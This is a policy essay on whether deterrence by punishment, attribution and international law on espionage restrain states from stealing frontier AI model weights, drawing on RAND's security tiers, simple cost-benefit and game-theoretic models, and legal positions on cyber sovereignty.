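# Political costs, attribution and deterrence as limits on state theft of AI weights

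## The difference between being able to steal AI weights and choosing to

An AI model's weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, over months and on thousands of specialized chips, until the model gives useful answers. They encode nearly everything the model can do. Weight theft means copying them without authorization, either by breaking into the computers that store them or through an insider. Security specialists worry most about theft by states, because an intelligence service can bring money, patience and methods that a criminal gang lacks. But a state that could steal the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) might still choose not to, if its leaders expected the victim's government to catch them, name them publicly and punish them. It is unclear how much protection that expectation gives.

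### What a thief would get

Copying an AI model's weights is far cheaper than training the model. In its study of how to secure weights, the American research organization RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief avoids that cost and, according to RAND, needs only two things besides the weights: computing power to run the model, which on 2024 estimates cost less than half a cent for every 750 words or so, and the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. The architecture is a far smaller piece of information and many more employees know it. A thief may also be able to work it out from the weights.

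A government with a large budget may care less about saving money than about getting something it cannot buy. The best closed models, whose owners keep the weights private, outperform the ones that anyone can download. A state running its own copy of a closed model could remove the safeguards and use it without a company monitoring its queries. It could also give the copy to domestic firms. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, a competitor can serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost. The state could also search the copy for weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can use downloadable models to find flaws in similar closed ones, and an exact copy would presumably work better.

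Stealing weights also differs from stealing an object because the thief takes only a copy. The original stays where it was, the model goes on answering customers, and the owner may notice nothing. If anything gives the thief away, it is the copying itself. Frontier models fill terabytes of storage, and RAND counts that size as a help to defenders because it makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor. The owner also cannot get the stolen copy back. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall openly published weights once people have downloaded them, and the same is true of stolen ones. A government that proves a theft can punish the culprit but cannot undo the loss, so any restraint that political costs provide has to work before the theft happens.

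### The argument that determined states will succeed

This argument uses terms from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. RAND sorted attacks into five tiers of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and matched each to a security level (SL1 to SL5) meant to stop it.

| Tier | Operations it covers |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
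| OC2 | Opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks by professional hackers |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 of them a year |
| OC5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states make their top priority |

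The argument that a determined state will sooner or later have the weights draws a conclusion about what a state will do from premises about what it can do. The most capable states can mount OC5 operations, and RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5, the level meant to stop them, was "currently not possible". The companies still seem to be far from that level. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below level 3, the level for keeping out criminals (cited in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The weights are valuable, and a state can try again after each failure and needs to succeed only once. None of this shows that a state will choose to steal them, and the word "determined" simply assumes that its government has already decided to.

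The chance that a state steals AI weights depends on how many times it tries as well as on how likely each attempt is to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a one-in-five chance per attempt, ten attempts give an 89 percent chance of at least one success. With no attempts the chance is zero, however weak the security. Better security lowers p, while fear of the consequences lowers n, because a government chooses how many attempts to make.

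RAND's tiers don't determine n. RAND defines OC5 as operations that a state has made a top priority, so the tier describes a government that has already decided to steal. RAND also scored each tier from 1 to 5 on 38 methods of attack. The scores allow for whether an attacker would be willing to use a method, given its costs and risks, but only "when necessary to steal model weights", so they also assume that the attacker has decided to steal. That assumption is sensible for planning defenses, but it makes the scores a poor way to predict thefts. For example, one of the methods is a military takeover. Several armies could seize a data center, and the reason to expect that they won't has little to do with its physical security.

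The claim about capability is also uncertain. RAND's experts disagreed most about the top tiers. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Anthropic disputes how the press described the 2026 assessments, saying that RAND made them without access to the company's internal systems. But Faisal also reports that in its own August 2026 risk report, the company put state attackers who use new combinations of zero-days (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) outside the scope of its current safeguards. A leading state could therefore probably get the weights if it tried hard, though whether one would try is a separate question.

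### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an act they could attempt. Deterrence by denial makes the attempt likely to fail, as when a cyclist locks a bicycle to a railing and a thief therefore leaves it alone. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act easy but threatens a penalty afterwards. Many tram systems, for example, have no gates, so anyone can ride without paying, but most passengers pay, partly out of honesty and partly because an inspector may fine them if they don't.

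RAND's security levels are a form of denial. If companies cannot reach the highest level for years, deterring the states in the top tier will depend mostly on punishment. Some specialists have drawn that conclusion. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked what AI security needs. They ranked developing a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as most important, which suggests that they did not think an adequate one existed.

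Denial and punishment also reinforce each other. Stealing from a well-guarded target takes longer and requires more people and more steps, and somebody may notice at any step.

For punishment to deter, five things have to hold, each depending on the ones before it:

1. Someone discovers the theft.
2. Investigators identify the culprit, and the government behind it if there is one.
3. The victim's government decides to act.
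4. The penalty hurts the people who ordered the theft.
5. The thief foresaw all of this before starting.

A penalty deters a government only if the government expects it when deciding whether to steal. An undeserved reputation for catching thieves can therefore deter theft, and an excellent detection system has no deterrent effect if foreign governments don't know about it.

Deterrence requires that a theft be discovered, attributed and punished, and strength at one step cannot make up for failure at another. A state that sees a one-in-twenty chance of discovery has little reason to worry about possible sanctions. Weights are hard to protect this way because copying a file can go unnoticed, unlike a missile strike. RAND notes that most "advanced persistent threats", skilled groups such as state hacking units that settle into a network for the long term, go undiscovered for years. Even after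 discovery, investigators need technical traces and intelligence to name the culprit, and a government that has both may still hold back, say to protect a source or a trade negotiation.

### No confirmed public case, and four explanations

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND did, however, count one certain case, and arguably two, in which a model that was among the best of its time leaked permanently. It cited a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024. RAND does not connect either leak to a state.

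The closest case since then came in October 2026, when hackers twice broke into Fireworks AI, a California company that runs models for other firms. The company's first notice reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets. On October 24 the hackers returned through a cloud provider. According to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), the company confirmed in November that they had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" but not weights, and reports that investigators traced the first break-in to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. The case falls well short of a state stealing a frontier model, because the hackers were apparently criminals, the files were partial, and the models belonged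 to Fireworks' customers.

It is tempting to read this clean record as a success for deterrence. At least four different stories would produce it.

Some states may want AI weights and be able to steal them, but hold back for fear of the consequences. Such restraint leaves little evidence, because there is no theft to make public and any record of the decision stays in a closed archive for decades.

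Another possible explanation is that states have tried to steal weights and the defenses held. This is hard to accept as the whole explanation, given what outsiders know about company security. Researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. If a firm that size can get in, an intelligence service surely can. But after getting into a company's network, a thief must still copy terabytes of data out of the place where the weights are stored. Companies also have little reason to publicize the attacks they stop.

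States may also not want the weights badly enough to steal them, because cheaper substitutes exist. One is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's outputs, copying much of its behavior without touching the weights. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Another substitute is a model that anyone can download for free. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best of these were less than a year behind the best closed models. This weakens the motive for theft but doesn't remove it, since a lead of some months may be worth a great deal to a government that thinks it is in a race.

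Someone may already have stolen AI weights without the public knowing. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they were aware of had never become public. Since those experts knew about the attacks, a theft can stay secret from the public even when the victim has noticed it. The company and its government may have kept quiet, and any punishment may have happened in private too. A state could also keep its copy inside its own agencies, where no outsider would see what the model produced.

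Suppose an observer starts by giving each of these four explanations for the silence a 25 percent chance. Under the three without a theft (deterrence, defense and lack of interest), silence is certain. Suppose a real theft would have had an 80 percent chance of staying out of the news. The observer should then lower the probability of a theft to 0.8/3.8, or 21 percent, and raise each of the others to about 26 percent. If a theft had only an even chance of staying hidden, its probability would fall to 14 percent. These inputs are invented, but whatever their values, the silence does not change the relative odds of deterrence, defense and lack of interest, because it is equally likely under all three.

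Different explanations can also hold for different states, or for one state in different years. To attribute a state's restraint to deterrence, a researcher would have to find a government that was able to steal the weights and wanted them, and then see its behavior change when the consequences it expected changed. Nobody can do that yet for weights, because there are no confirmed thefts to count. Governments' behavior toward older kinds of commercial secrets is better documented.

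## How a state would weigh a theft against its costs

A government that considers stealing a model's weights stands to gain if the operation works, and to lose if the victim's government finds out and responds. In money terms, the theft pays when

p × V > c + q × a × r × L

The left side is the expected gain, where p is the chance of ending up with a usable copy and V is what that copy is worth beyond what the state could get by its next-best route, such as distillation or a free download. On the right, c is the cost of the operation. It includes staff, tools and lost access, since a hacking unit that has spent a year getting into a company's network may be detected when it copies terabytes out. The other four terms make up the expected penalty: q is the chance that someone discovers the theft, a is the chance that investigators then identify the right state, r is the chance that the victim's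 government responds once it knows, and L is the loss that this response adds to whatever the state would have suffered anyway.

All of these are the thief's own estimates, whether or not they are accurate.

### An invented example

Outsiders cannot put real values on these terms, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a copy is worth $10 billion, the state has an even chance of getting it (p = 0.5), and the operation costs $0.2 billion. The state's expected gain is $5 billion, or $4.8 billion after costs. If q = 0.6, a = 0.8 and r = 0.3, the chance that the theft ends in punishment is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 14.4 percent, which is about one in seven. To deter the theft, the penalty L must therefore exceed about seven times the net gain, or roughly $33 billion.

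| Change to the example | Expected gain after costs | Chance of punishment | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.8bn | 14.4% | $33bn |
| Response more likely (r = 0.9) | $4.8bn | 43.2% | $11bn |
| Better security (p = 0.25) | $2.3bn | 14.4% | $16bn |
| More valuable model (V = $100bn) | $49.8bn | 14.4% | $346bn |

Tripling r cuts the necessary penalty to a third. Better discovery and attribution could not cut it as much here, because q and a are already high. Certain discovery would lower the penalty to $20 billion, and certain attribution would lower it to about $27 billion. These results depend on the invented inputs. State hackers often go unnoticed for years, so 0.6 may be too high for q. If q were 0.05, the penalty would have to exceed $400 billion, and improving discovery would reduce it most. The value of 0.3 for r is also not an estimate of how often governments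 punish hacking.

Better security lowers p, and with it the expected gain from a theft. Halving p cuts the penalty needed to deter the theft by slightly more than half, because the expected prize shrinks while the cost of the operation stays the same. If p fell to 2 percent, the expected prize would only equal the cost of the operation, even before any penalty. The leading companies are probably a long way from that level of security.

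The last row is the most worrying. When V grows tenfold, so does the penalty needed to deter the theft, and raising r to 0.9 would still leave that penalty at about $115 billion. Imposing a loss that large would probably take something like a trade war, which would also hurt the country that started it. So whether punishment can deter theft depends heavily on V.

### What a stolen copy is worth

The main reason to think V is small is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026. On its index of capabilities, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese open model DeepSeek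 V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

An intelligence service may care more about a model's hacking ability than its general ability, and the closed models' lead seems somewhat longer in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts that lead at six to seven months as of October 2026. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking.

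A short lead also means that stolen weights lose value quickly, so delaying a thief helps the defender even when the theft eventually succeeds. Suppose the copy in the invented example earns its $10 billion over four months, with earnings falling steadily to zero as free models catch up. A thief who needs two months to get the copy running collects only $2.5 billion, and a penalty of about $7 billion is then enough to deter the theft.

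A shortage of chips can raise or lower V. US export curbs have kept the most advanced chips from Chinese firms, which according to DW (2026) have concentrated on open models built on "good enough" technology. A state without enough chips cannot offer a stolen model to millions of users. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post by Banerjee, argues that a country like Russia could not compete with OpenAI on price because it lacks the hardware and scale. This weakens *CloakLM*'s point that competitors could serve stolen models at negligible cost, at least for thieves who are short of chips. But training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running it for a few hundred people, so a state with few chips also saves the most by stealing. The shortage may hardly matter to a hacking unit that wants one very good private assistant.

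V could be very large if the developer has not released the stolen model. Banerjee imagines a company whose internal model makes its AI research five times as fast. No freely downloadable model could substitute for it, and a thief could use it to speed up its own research, improve its position in the AI race and perhaps overtake the company. The factor of five is hypothetical, and a thief would probably get less than the full speed-up, since research also takes skilled people and chips for experiments.

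Codebreaking could also make stolen weights very valuable. Faisal reports that on December 2, 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. If unreleased models helped make those discoveries, a state with copies might repeat the work in secret and read other governments' messages. This access is hard to price, but to an intelligence agency it could easily be worth more than the model's commercial value.

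### What the formula leaves out

The inequality treats a state as one person adding up money. In a real government, the intelligence service that steals the weights gets the credit, while exporters and the trade ministry bear the losses from sanctions. If the officials who approve the operation feel only a quarter of the loss, the penalty needed to deter the theft in the example rises from $33 billion to $133 billion. Rivalry between agencies can also stop a theft, for instance when a foreign ministry preparing a summit persuades the leader to call off anything embarrassing.

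Leaders also discount distant losses. The stolen model is useful within weeks, whereas an investigation, a political decision and a round of sanctions might take two years. If a leader counts a loss two years away at half its size, it would take the prospect of a $67 billion loss to deter the theft.

The calculation changes again if the state plans to steal every new model, because some penalties work only once. A government cannot ban the same exports twice. Suppose the state commits ten thefts on the terms of the example, and the victim's government can impose only one penalty, after the first theft it punishes. The chance of punishment rises to 79 percent, but the expected gain rises tenfold, and the penalty needed to deter the state is about $61 billion. On the other hand, a company that discovers one theft will tighten its security, so a thief might get only one chance and would want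 to save it for the best model. Banerjee raises this possibility but adds that attackers may well get many chances because security is hard. If the state does get only one chance, the loss from using it up belongs in c and could be by far the largest part of it.

A penalty does not deter theft if the state expects it anyway. For example, a state that is already under chip controls, and expects them to tighten whatever it does, loses nothing extra if the victim's government tightens them after a theft. L includes only the loss that the theft adds, which may be very small even if the threat sounds severe.

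The terms also affect each other. A state that keeps its copy inside one agency runs little risk of discovery but gets only part of the value. If it gives the copy to domestic firms, both V and q rise, because the original developer might recognize its own model.

### Deterrence when several states are suspects

In the inequality, a and r are fixed, but in practice they depend on whom the victim suspects, and therefore on how other states behave. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) model this in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, with one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker, picked at random, gets an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a signal, which represents all the evidence on whether an attack happened and who was behind it. This evidence can lead the defender to miss an attack,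 blame the wrong attacker, or see an attack where there was none.

The defender benefits from punishing the guilty party but is harmed if it punishes an innocent one. If that harm is 1 and the benefit of retaliating is y, the defender retaliates against a suspect when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − y. If y is 0.25, for example, it must be more than 75 percent sure of the suspect's guilt.

An attacker weighs its gain against how much attacking would increase its risk of punishment. The simple inequality assumes that a state that steals nothing faces no such risk. Suppose instead that the state in the invented example sees a 10 percent chance of punishment even if it behaves, say because American officials might mistake a strong homegrown model for a stolen one. Stealing then raises its risk only from 10 to 14.4 percent, and the penalty needed to deter it rises from $33 billion to $109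 billion. Careless accusations therefore make theft harder for the accuser to deter, because they give an innocent state less reason not to steal.

The model's central result is that attackers can hide behind one another. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others face less risk and attack more often. Wolitzky told MIT News that a habit of blaming Russia and China for every attack would let North Korea and Iran act with impunity. Some attackers also plant false evidence. Baliga and colleagues cite the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, in which American officials said Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses. They also find that the most attractive states to imitate are aggressive, easy to detect or easy to identify.

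Baliga and colleagues show that some improvements in detection and attribution strengthen deterrence, but not all do. Reducing false alarms always helps. Catching more attacks helps if the new evidence clearly identifies the culprit, or if investigators become better at noticing attacks in general and no worse at telling suspects apart. But the defender can be better off missing an attack entirely than noticing it without enough evidence to punish the attacker, because ambiguous cases make the evidence against everyone else less clear.

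Better detection can also backfire this way. In one of their examples, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers. Iran retaliates only when it is at least 75 percent certain who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but evidence that points to Saudi Arabia is always right. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half. Then Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but the evidence from them points to Saudi Arabia. Iran can no longer trust evidence against Saudi Arabia, so it stops acting on it, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. That makes the evidence against Israel less reliable too. In the end, Iran never retaliates and both countries attack whenever they can.

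Sharper identification can lead to more attacks even with a single suspect. In another example, the United States sees what look like attacks from North Korean servers, though some are false alarms. North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities, and the United States retaliates two-thirds of the time when it sees this evidence. American analysts then discover a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they find it in a quarter of its attacks. When they find it, the United States always retaliates. When they don't, they are less sure the attack was real, and the United States retaliates only a third of the time. As a result, North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities.

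Both problems could arise with weights. An alarm that goes off when terabytes leave a data center might reveal a theft without showing who was behind it. If any of several states could have ordered most of the newly detected thefts, the alarm might weaken deterrence. And if developers could prove that a foreign model was a copy of their own, governments might become reluctant to act without such proof in other cases. These are possibilities in a theoretical model rather than forecasts, and an alarm that helps stop the copying would still be worth having.

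The model suits espionage. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) opens with the theft of secret fighter-jet plans from an American contractor, apparently by China, although others could easily have faked the evidence. But some of the model's assumptions fit weight theft badly. The defender always wants to punish any culprit it is sure of, so the model leaves out cases where a government knows who did it but holds back to protect a trade deal. In the invented example, where r is 0.3, that reluctance is the biggest weakness. The model also assumes that attackers don't care whether others succeed. States in an AI race probably do care, and a theft by one might make its rivals more eager to steal.

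The hiding effect also requires several plausible suspects. Only a handful of states can mount the most demanding operations in RAND's top tier, so a theft from a very well-guarded company would leave a short list of suspects, while weaker security would lengthen it. Strong security thus supports deterrence by punishment as well as by denial, because attribution is easier when few states could have broken in.

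Baliga and colleagues then consider a defender that can commit in advance to a retaliation policy. Under the best such policy, all attackers attack less, though the defender does not retaliate more in every case. In their numerical example, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time after either middling or strong evidence. A defender with a commitment retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after middling evidence, because a middling signal is more likely to be a false alarm once attacks become rare. Baliga and colleagues also find that adding a harsher form of retaliation always strengthens deterrence, while adding a milder one can weaken it by tempting the defender to use it instead. A government that can answer weight theft with a symbolic sanction may do so when it would otherwise have imposed a serious one.

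A defender may also deter attackers by advertising its ability to retaliate. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) shows that such signals can sometimes work even if they are noisy and attribution is uncertain.

### When the victim prefers to say nothing

Baliga and colleagues assume that a victim wants to punish its attacker, whereas Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, treat punishment as a choice. Their "blame game" has one attacker and one victim. The attacker is either vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it, or not. A "knowledgeable" victim can tell which, and any other victim has to guess. After an attack, the victim decides whether to blame the attacker. Silence can hurt the victim, for example by causing public anger at a government that does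 nothing, but blaming an attacker that the victim cannot hurt makes the victim look weak. In one of their examples, Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building. Syria could have named Israel but had no good way to retaliate, and at first it did not even acknowledge the attack.

A victim that has to guess should blame the attacker if the probability that it is vulnerable exceeds

(cost of blaming in vain − cost of silence) ÷ (gain from blaming successfully + cost of blaming in vain)

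Suppose that, in arbitrary units, a victim loses 4 if it blames the attacker in vain, loses 1 if it stays silent and gains 2 if the blame succeeds. It should blame the attacker if it thinks the attacker is more than 50 percent likely to be vulnerable to blame. If public anger raises the loss from silence to 3, the threshold drops to 17 percent. So a theft the public has heard about is more likely to lead to an accusation than one known only to the company and its government.

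An invulnerable attacker always attacks, while a vulnerable one that expects blame attacks only if its gain exceeds the loss from being blamed. If a victim that doesn't know who attacked is too unsure to blame anyone, a vulnerable attacker holds back only when the probability that the victim knows exceeds the gain divided by that loss. This is the inequality from the start of this section, assuming that the operation costs nothing and that success and a response are certain.

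Edwards and colleagues conclude that victims rarely benefit from improving their own ability to attribute attacks, and that the only effective deterrents are reducing the attacker's gain and increasing its loss. The first claim seems too strong, since by their own reasoning a vulnerable attacker may hold back because it fears that the victim knows. But they are right about attackers with nothing to lose. Naming North Korea as the thief of a model's weights would probably change little because it has little trade left to cut off, while a large exporter has much more at stake.

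Retaliation in kind is also a weak threat. Edwards and colleagues point out that China or North Korea might want American industrial secrets but do not always have secrets that the United States would want. Similarly, if a country's best models are free to download, the victim has no weights worth stealing in return. It would have to penalize the theft by other means, such as trade or diplomacy.

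The blame game assumes that the attacker keeps its gain whether or not the victim blames it, which suits weight theft very well because a thief keeps its copy either way. Other assumptions are less realistic. The victim in the game always knows that an attack has happened, so the game leaves out thefts that nobody notices. The victim is also a single player, whereas with weights a company would usually discover the theft and a government would decide how to respond. A company may stay silent because publicity could worry its customers and shareholders, and its government might then never learn enough to make a choice.

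The game also has stable outcomes in which the attacker attacks and the victim knowingly says nothing. This can happen when the attacker is invulnerable and silence harms the victim less than a futile accusation would. A government that found a foreign copy of an American model and had no good way to punish the thief might reasonably keep quiet.

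## What international law says about spying and stolen weights

When a state steals AI weights, the theft is almost certainly a crime under the victim state's own law, and prosecutors can charge the hackers, but that creates no obligation for the state that sent them. If the theft also broke international law, the victim has more ways to respond, and its allies have a shared legal reason to support it. International law can therefore affect both how likely a response is and how much it harms the state behind the theft. Whether the theft broke international law depends on how the hackers got in, what else they did there, and whose reading of the law one accepts.

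### A crime at home but not abroad

Nearly every country punishes foreign spies under its own law, but no treaty bans peacetime spying in general. Governments want to jail the spies they catch while still sending out their own. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes a trade-off between protection from other states' hackers and freedom for a state's own hackers.

Without a treaty, any rule on spying has to come from custom. A customary rule forms when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it or entitles them to it. The evidence on spying is hard to interpret because states spy constantly, and expel or prosecute the spies they catch, but seldom complain of a breach of international law. Scholars disagree about whether this makes spying permitted, unlawful or simply unregulated.

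Those who argue that international law permits spying say that states may do anything no rule forbids, and that the amount of spying suggests no rule forbids it. Some governments have passed laws that authorize their agencies to spy on other states. But governments accused of spying usually deny it instead of claiming a right to do it. Kurosaki cites the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, in which the court reasoned that a state weakens a customary rule by claiming that its conduct was lawful, not merely by breaching the rule.

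Terry (2024) argues in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* that cyber espionage is unlawful. A state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission, and hackers who copy files from a server act where the server is, even if they are in another country. Terry adds that the target country's own authorities would often need a court order to get the same data, which suggests that taking it is an exercise of state power. The rule does not require damage. An aircraft that crosses a border without permission violates sovereignty even if it touches nothing, and American officials called the Chinese surveillance balloon of 2023 a clear violation for the same reason.

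The comparison with aircraft is weaker than it looks because states came to treat satellites differently. According to a US Defense Department study quoted by Jensen (2018) in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the first satellites seemed harmless and nobody could stop them, so states quickly accepted that spacecraft may pass over any country. Whether a hacked server is more like airspace or outer space depends on what states come to accept.

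Most scholars hold that international law does not regulate spying as such. *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Opinio Juris, 2024) acknowledges that this is the majority view but argues that it is wrong. Under the majority view, spying is not exempt from the law's other rules. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 guide to the law on cyber operations by an international group of experts, takes this approach. Under its Rule 32, "peacetime cyber espionage by States does not per se violate international law", but the method of spying might. The manual binds no state, though several governments have endorsed parts of it.

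Jensen, one of the experts, reports that they defined cyber espionage as any secret or deceptive use of cyber capabilities to gather information. Copying weights fits that definition. It makes no difference that the victim is a company, because there is no general ban on economic espionage, according to *Peacetime cyber espionage* from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defense center that hosted the Tallinn project. Most of the experts thought that copying data remotely breaks no rule, but a few thought that it could become severe enough to be illegal. If any theft could be that severe, copying the world's most capable model probably would be.

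### A remote theft from a private company

Suppose a foreign military unit hacks into an AI company from its own country and copies its weights. Nothing stops working, and investigators later prove which state was responsible.

The victim state's best argument is that the intrusion violated its sovereignty, meaning its exclusive authority over its own territory. France and Britain have published opposite views on this. France's 2019 paper, in CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*, treats any cyberattack by another state on French digital systems as a breach of sovereignty. CCDCOE's lawyers read this as covering any unauthorized penetration. Under that reading, the thief would break the law by entering the system, before copying anything.

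Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a state can break. In her May 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers*, Suella Braverman, then attorney general, said that the general concept of sovereignty is too unclear to support any ban on cyber conduct beyond the existing ban on intervention. Few governments agree. Terry notes that France, Germany and Canada have explicitly rejected the British view, and that Britain had to add a reservation when NATO members reaffirmed the sovereignty rule in 2020.

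Many Western governments take a position between the two, close to that of the Tallinn Manual. They accept sovereignty as a rule but think a remote operation breaks it only by causing physical damage, stopping systems from working, or interfering with inherently governmental functions such as law enforcement. Copying weights does none of these, and the London research institute Chatham House points out that a private company's activity is not an inherently sovereign function.

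| Position on sovereignty | Who holds it | Does the remote theft violate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorized access is a violation | France, Iran, African Union (55 states) | Yes |
| Industrial cyber espionage may be a violation | Austria | Possibly |
| Only damage, disruption or interference with government is a violation | Canada, Germany, the Netherlands | Probably not |
| No separate rule exists | Britain | No |
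| No clear public position | United States | Unclear |

The American position matters most, because American companies own the leading closed models. In 2016 Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that remote operations on devices in another country do not in themselves violate international law, particularly if they have little or no effect there. He added that government lawyers were still studying when such operations would violate sovereignty (Visek 2025, *International Law and Cyberspace*). Kurosaki finds that the US government still avoids a clear answer, and that this has become awkward. The government has treated weights as a national security asset, for instance in an export control that it withdrew in May 2025, but its legal position gives it no clear ground for calling their theft unlawful. It is also hard to explain why a spy balloon violates American sovereignty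 but a remote intrusion into a data center might not, unless physical presence is the deciding factor.

Terry and Kurosaki both think custom is moving toward the French view. In early 2024 the African Union declared that any unauthorized access by one state to computer infrastructure in another is unlawful, however little harm it causes. That April, Austria published a paper that included industrial cyber espionage against corporations among the acts that may violate sovereignty.

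But counting governments doesn't settle the question, because custom also depends on what states do, especially the states it affects most. Terry counts China and Russia among the states that take the strict view because they objected to a cybercrime treaty that allows limited cross-border access to data. That objection is weak evidence of their views on espionage, and both spy on foreign networks on a massive scale. The law is unsettled for now, and a state caught stealing weights would have a respectable legal defense.

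Governments agree much more widely that international law prohibits intervention in another state's affairs, but intervention requires coercion. In *Nicaragua* the court tied coercion to choices that a state is entitled to make freely, such as its economic system or its foreign policy. Stealing weights doesn't interfere with those choices. Braverman's definition is broader and includes depriving a state of its freedom of control over such matters, even if the operation forced no identifiable decision. A government might argue that the theft took away its control over who gets the weights, but the same would be true of any secret whose export it restricts, and Braverman explicitly distinguishes coercion from routine information-gathering. It would be coercion if the thief threatened to publish the weights unless the victim's government dropped its chip controls.

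Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force. When governments apply this ban to hacking, they mostly ask whether the effects resemble those of conventional weapons, and the effects of copying a file clearly don't. France, however, does not rule out that an operation without physical effects could count. The Tallinn experts could not agree on a threshold, so they listed factors that governments would probably consider. Just Security's *France's Major Statement on International Law and Cyber* sets these out. Military involvement, a deep intrusion and a potentially severe loss would favor calling a weight theft a use of force. But the harm is indirect, slow to appear and hard to measure, which would count against it, as would the law's general presumption that espionage is legal. Calling the theft a use of force would also be a large step for any government that spies on others.

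The right of self-defense under Article 51 of the Charter requires an armed attack. The *Nicaragua* court reserved that term for the "most grave" forms of force, judged by their scale and effects, and excluded lesser incidents such as a border clash. The United States rejects this distinction and holds that any illegal use of force can justify self-defense. France holds that considerable economic damage can qualify as an armed attack. A stolen model could cost its owner billions, but the French examples are disasters that paralyze large parts of the economy or kill many people. If a state later used the stolen model to cause such a disaster, the victim would judge that attack separately, by its own effects. As of 2019, according to the French paper, no state had classed a cyberattack against itself as an armed attack.

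### How other facts change the answer

The law is stricter if a state sends someone to steal the weights in person. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that an agent who plugs a USB drive into a computer in another country violates that country's sovereignty, even if the agent only copies data. The rest saw espionage as an exception.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 09* analyses a fictional case similar to a weight theft. A military unit copies hundreds of terabytes of trade secrets from technology companies, with help from a diplomat at its embassy and an employee inside one of the firms. The paper concludes that the unit did not breach international law by what it did from its own country. The diplomat probably breached diplomatic law, because the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations bars states from using their embassies for spying. The diplomat's actions may also have violated sovereignty. The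 foreign state is responsible for the employee's actions only if it instructed, directed or controlled that person. A disgruntled researcher who copied the weights first and looked for a buyer afterwards would not meet that test.

Lawyers disagree about whether one such breach makes the whole operation unlawful. interface's *Cyber Red Flags* quotes the Tallinn experts' view that one unlawful aspect makes the cyber espionage unlawful, whereas *Scenario 09* holds the state responsible only for what the diplomat and the employee did. If an employee lets hackers in and they copy the weights from abroad, the loss of the weights is part of the violation on the Tallinn experts' view, which would justify a much larger response than *Scenario 09*'s reading.

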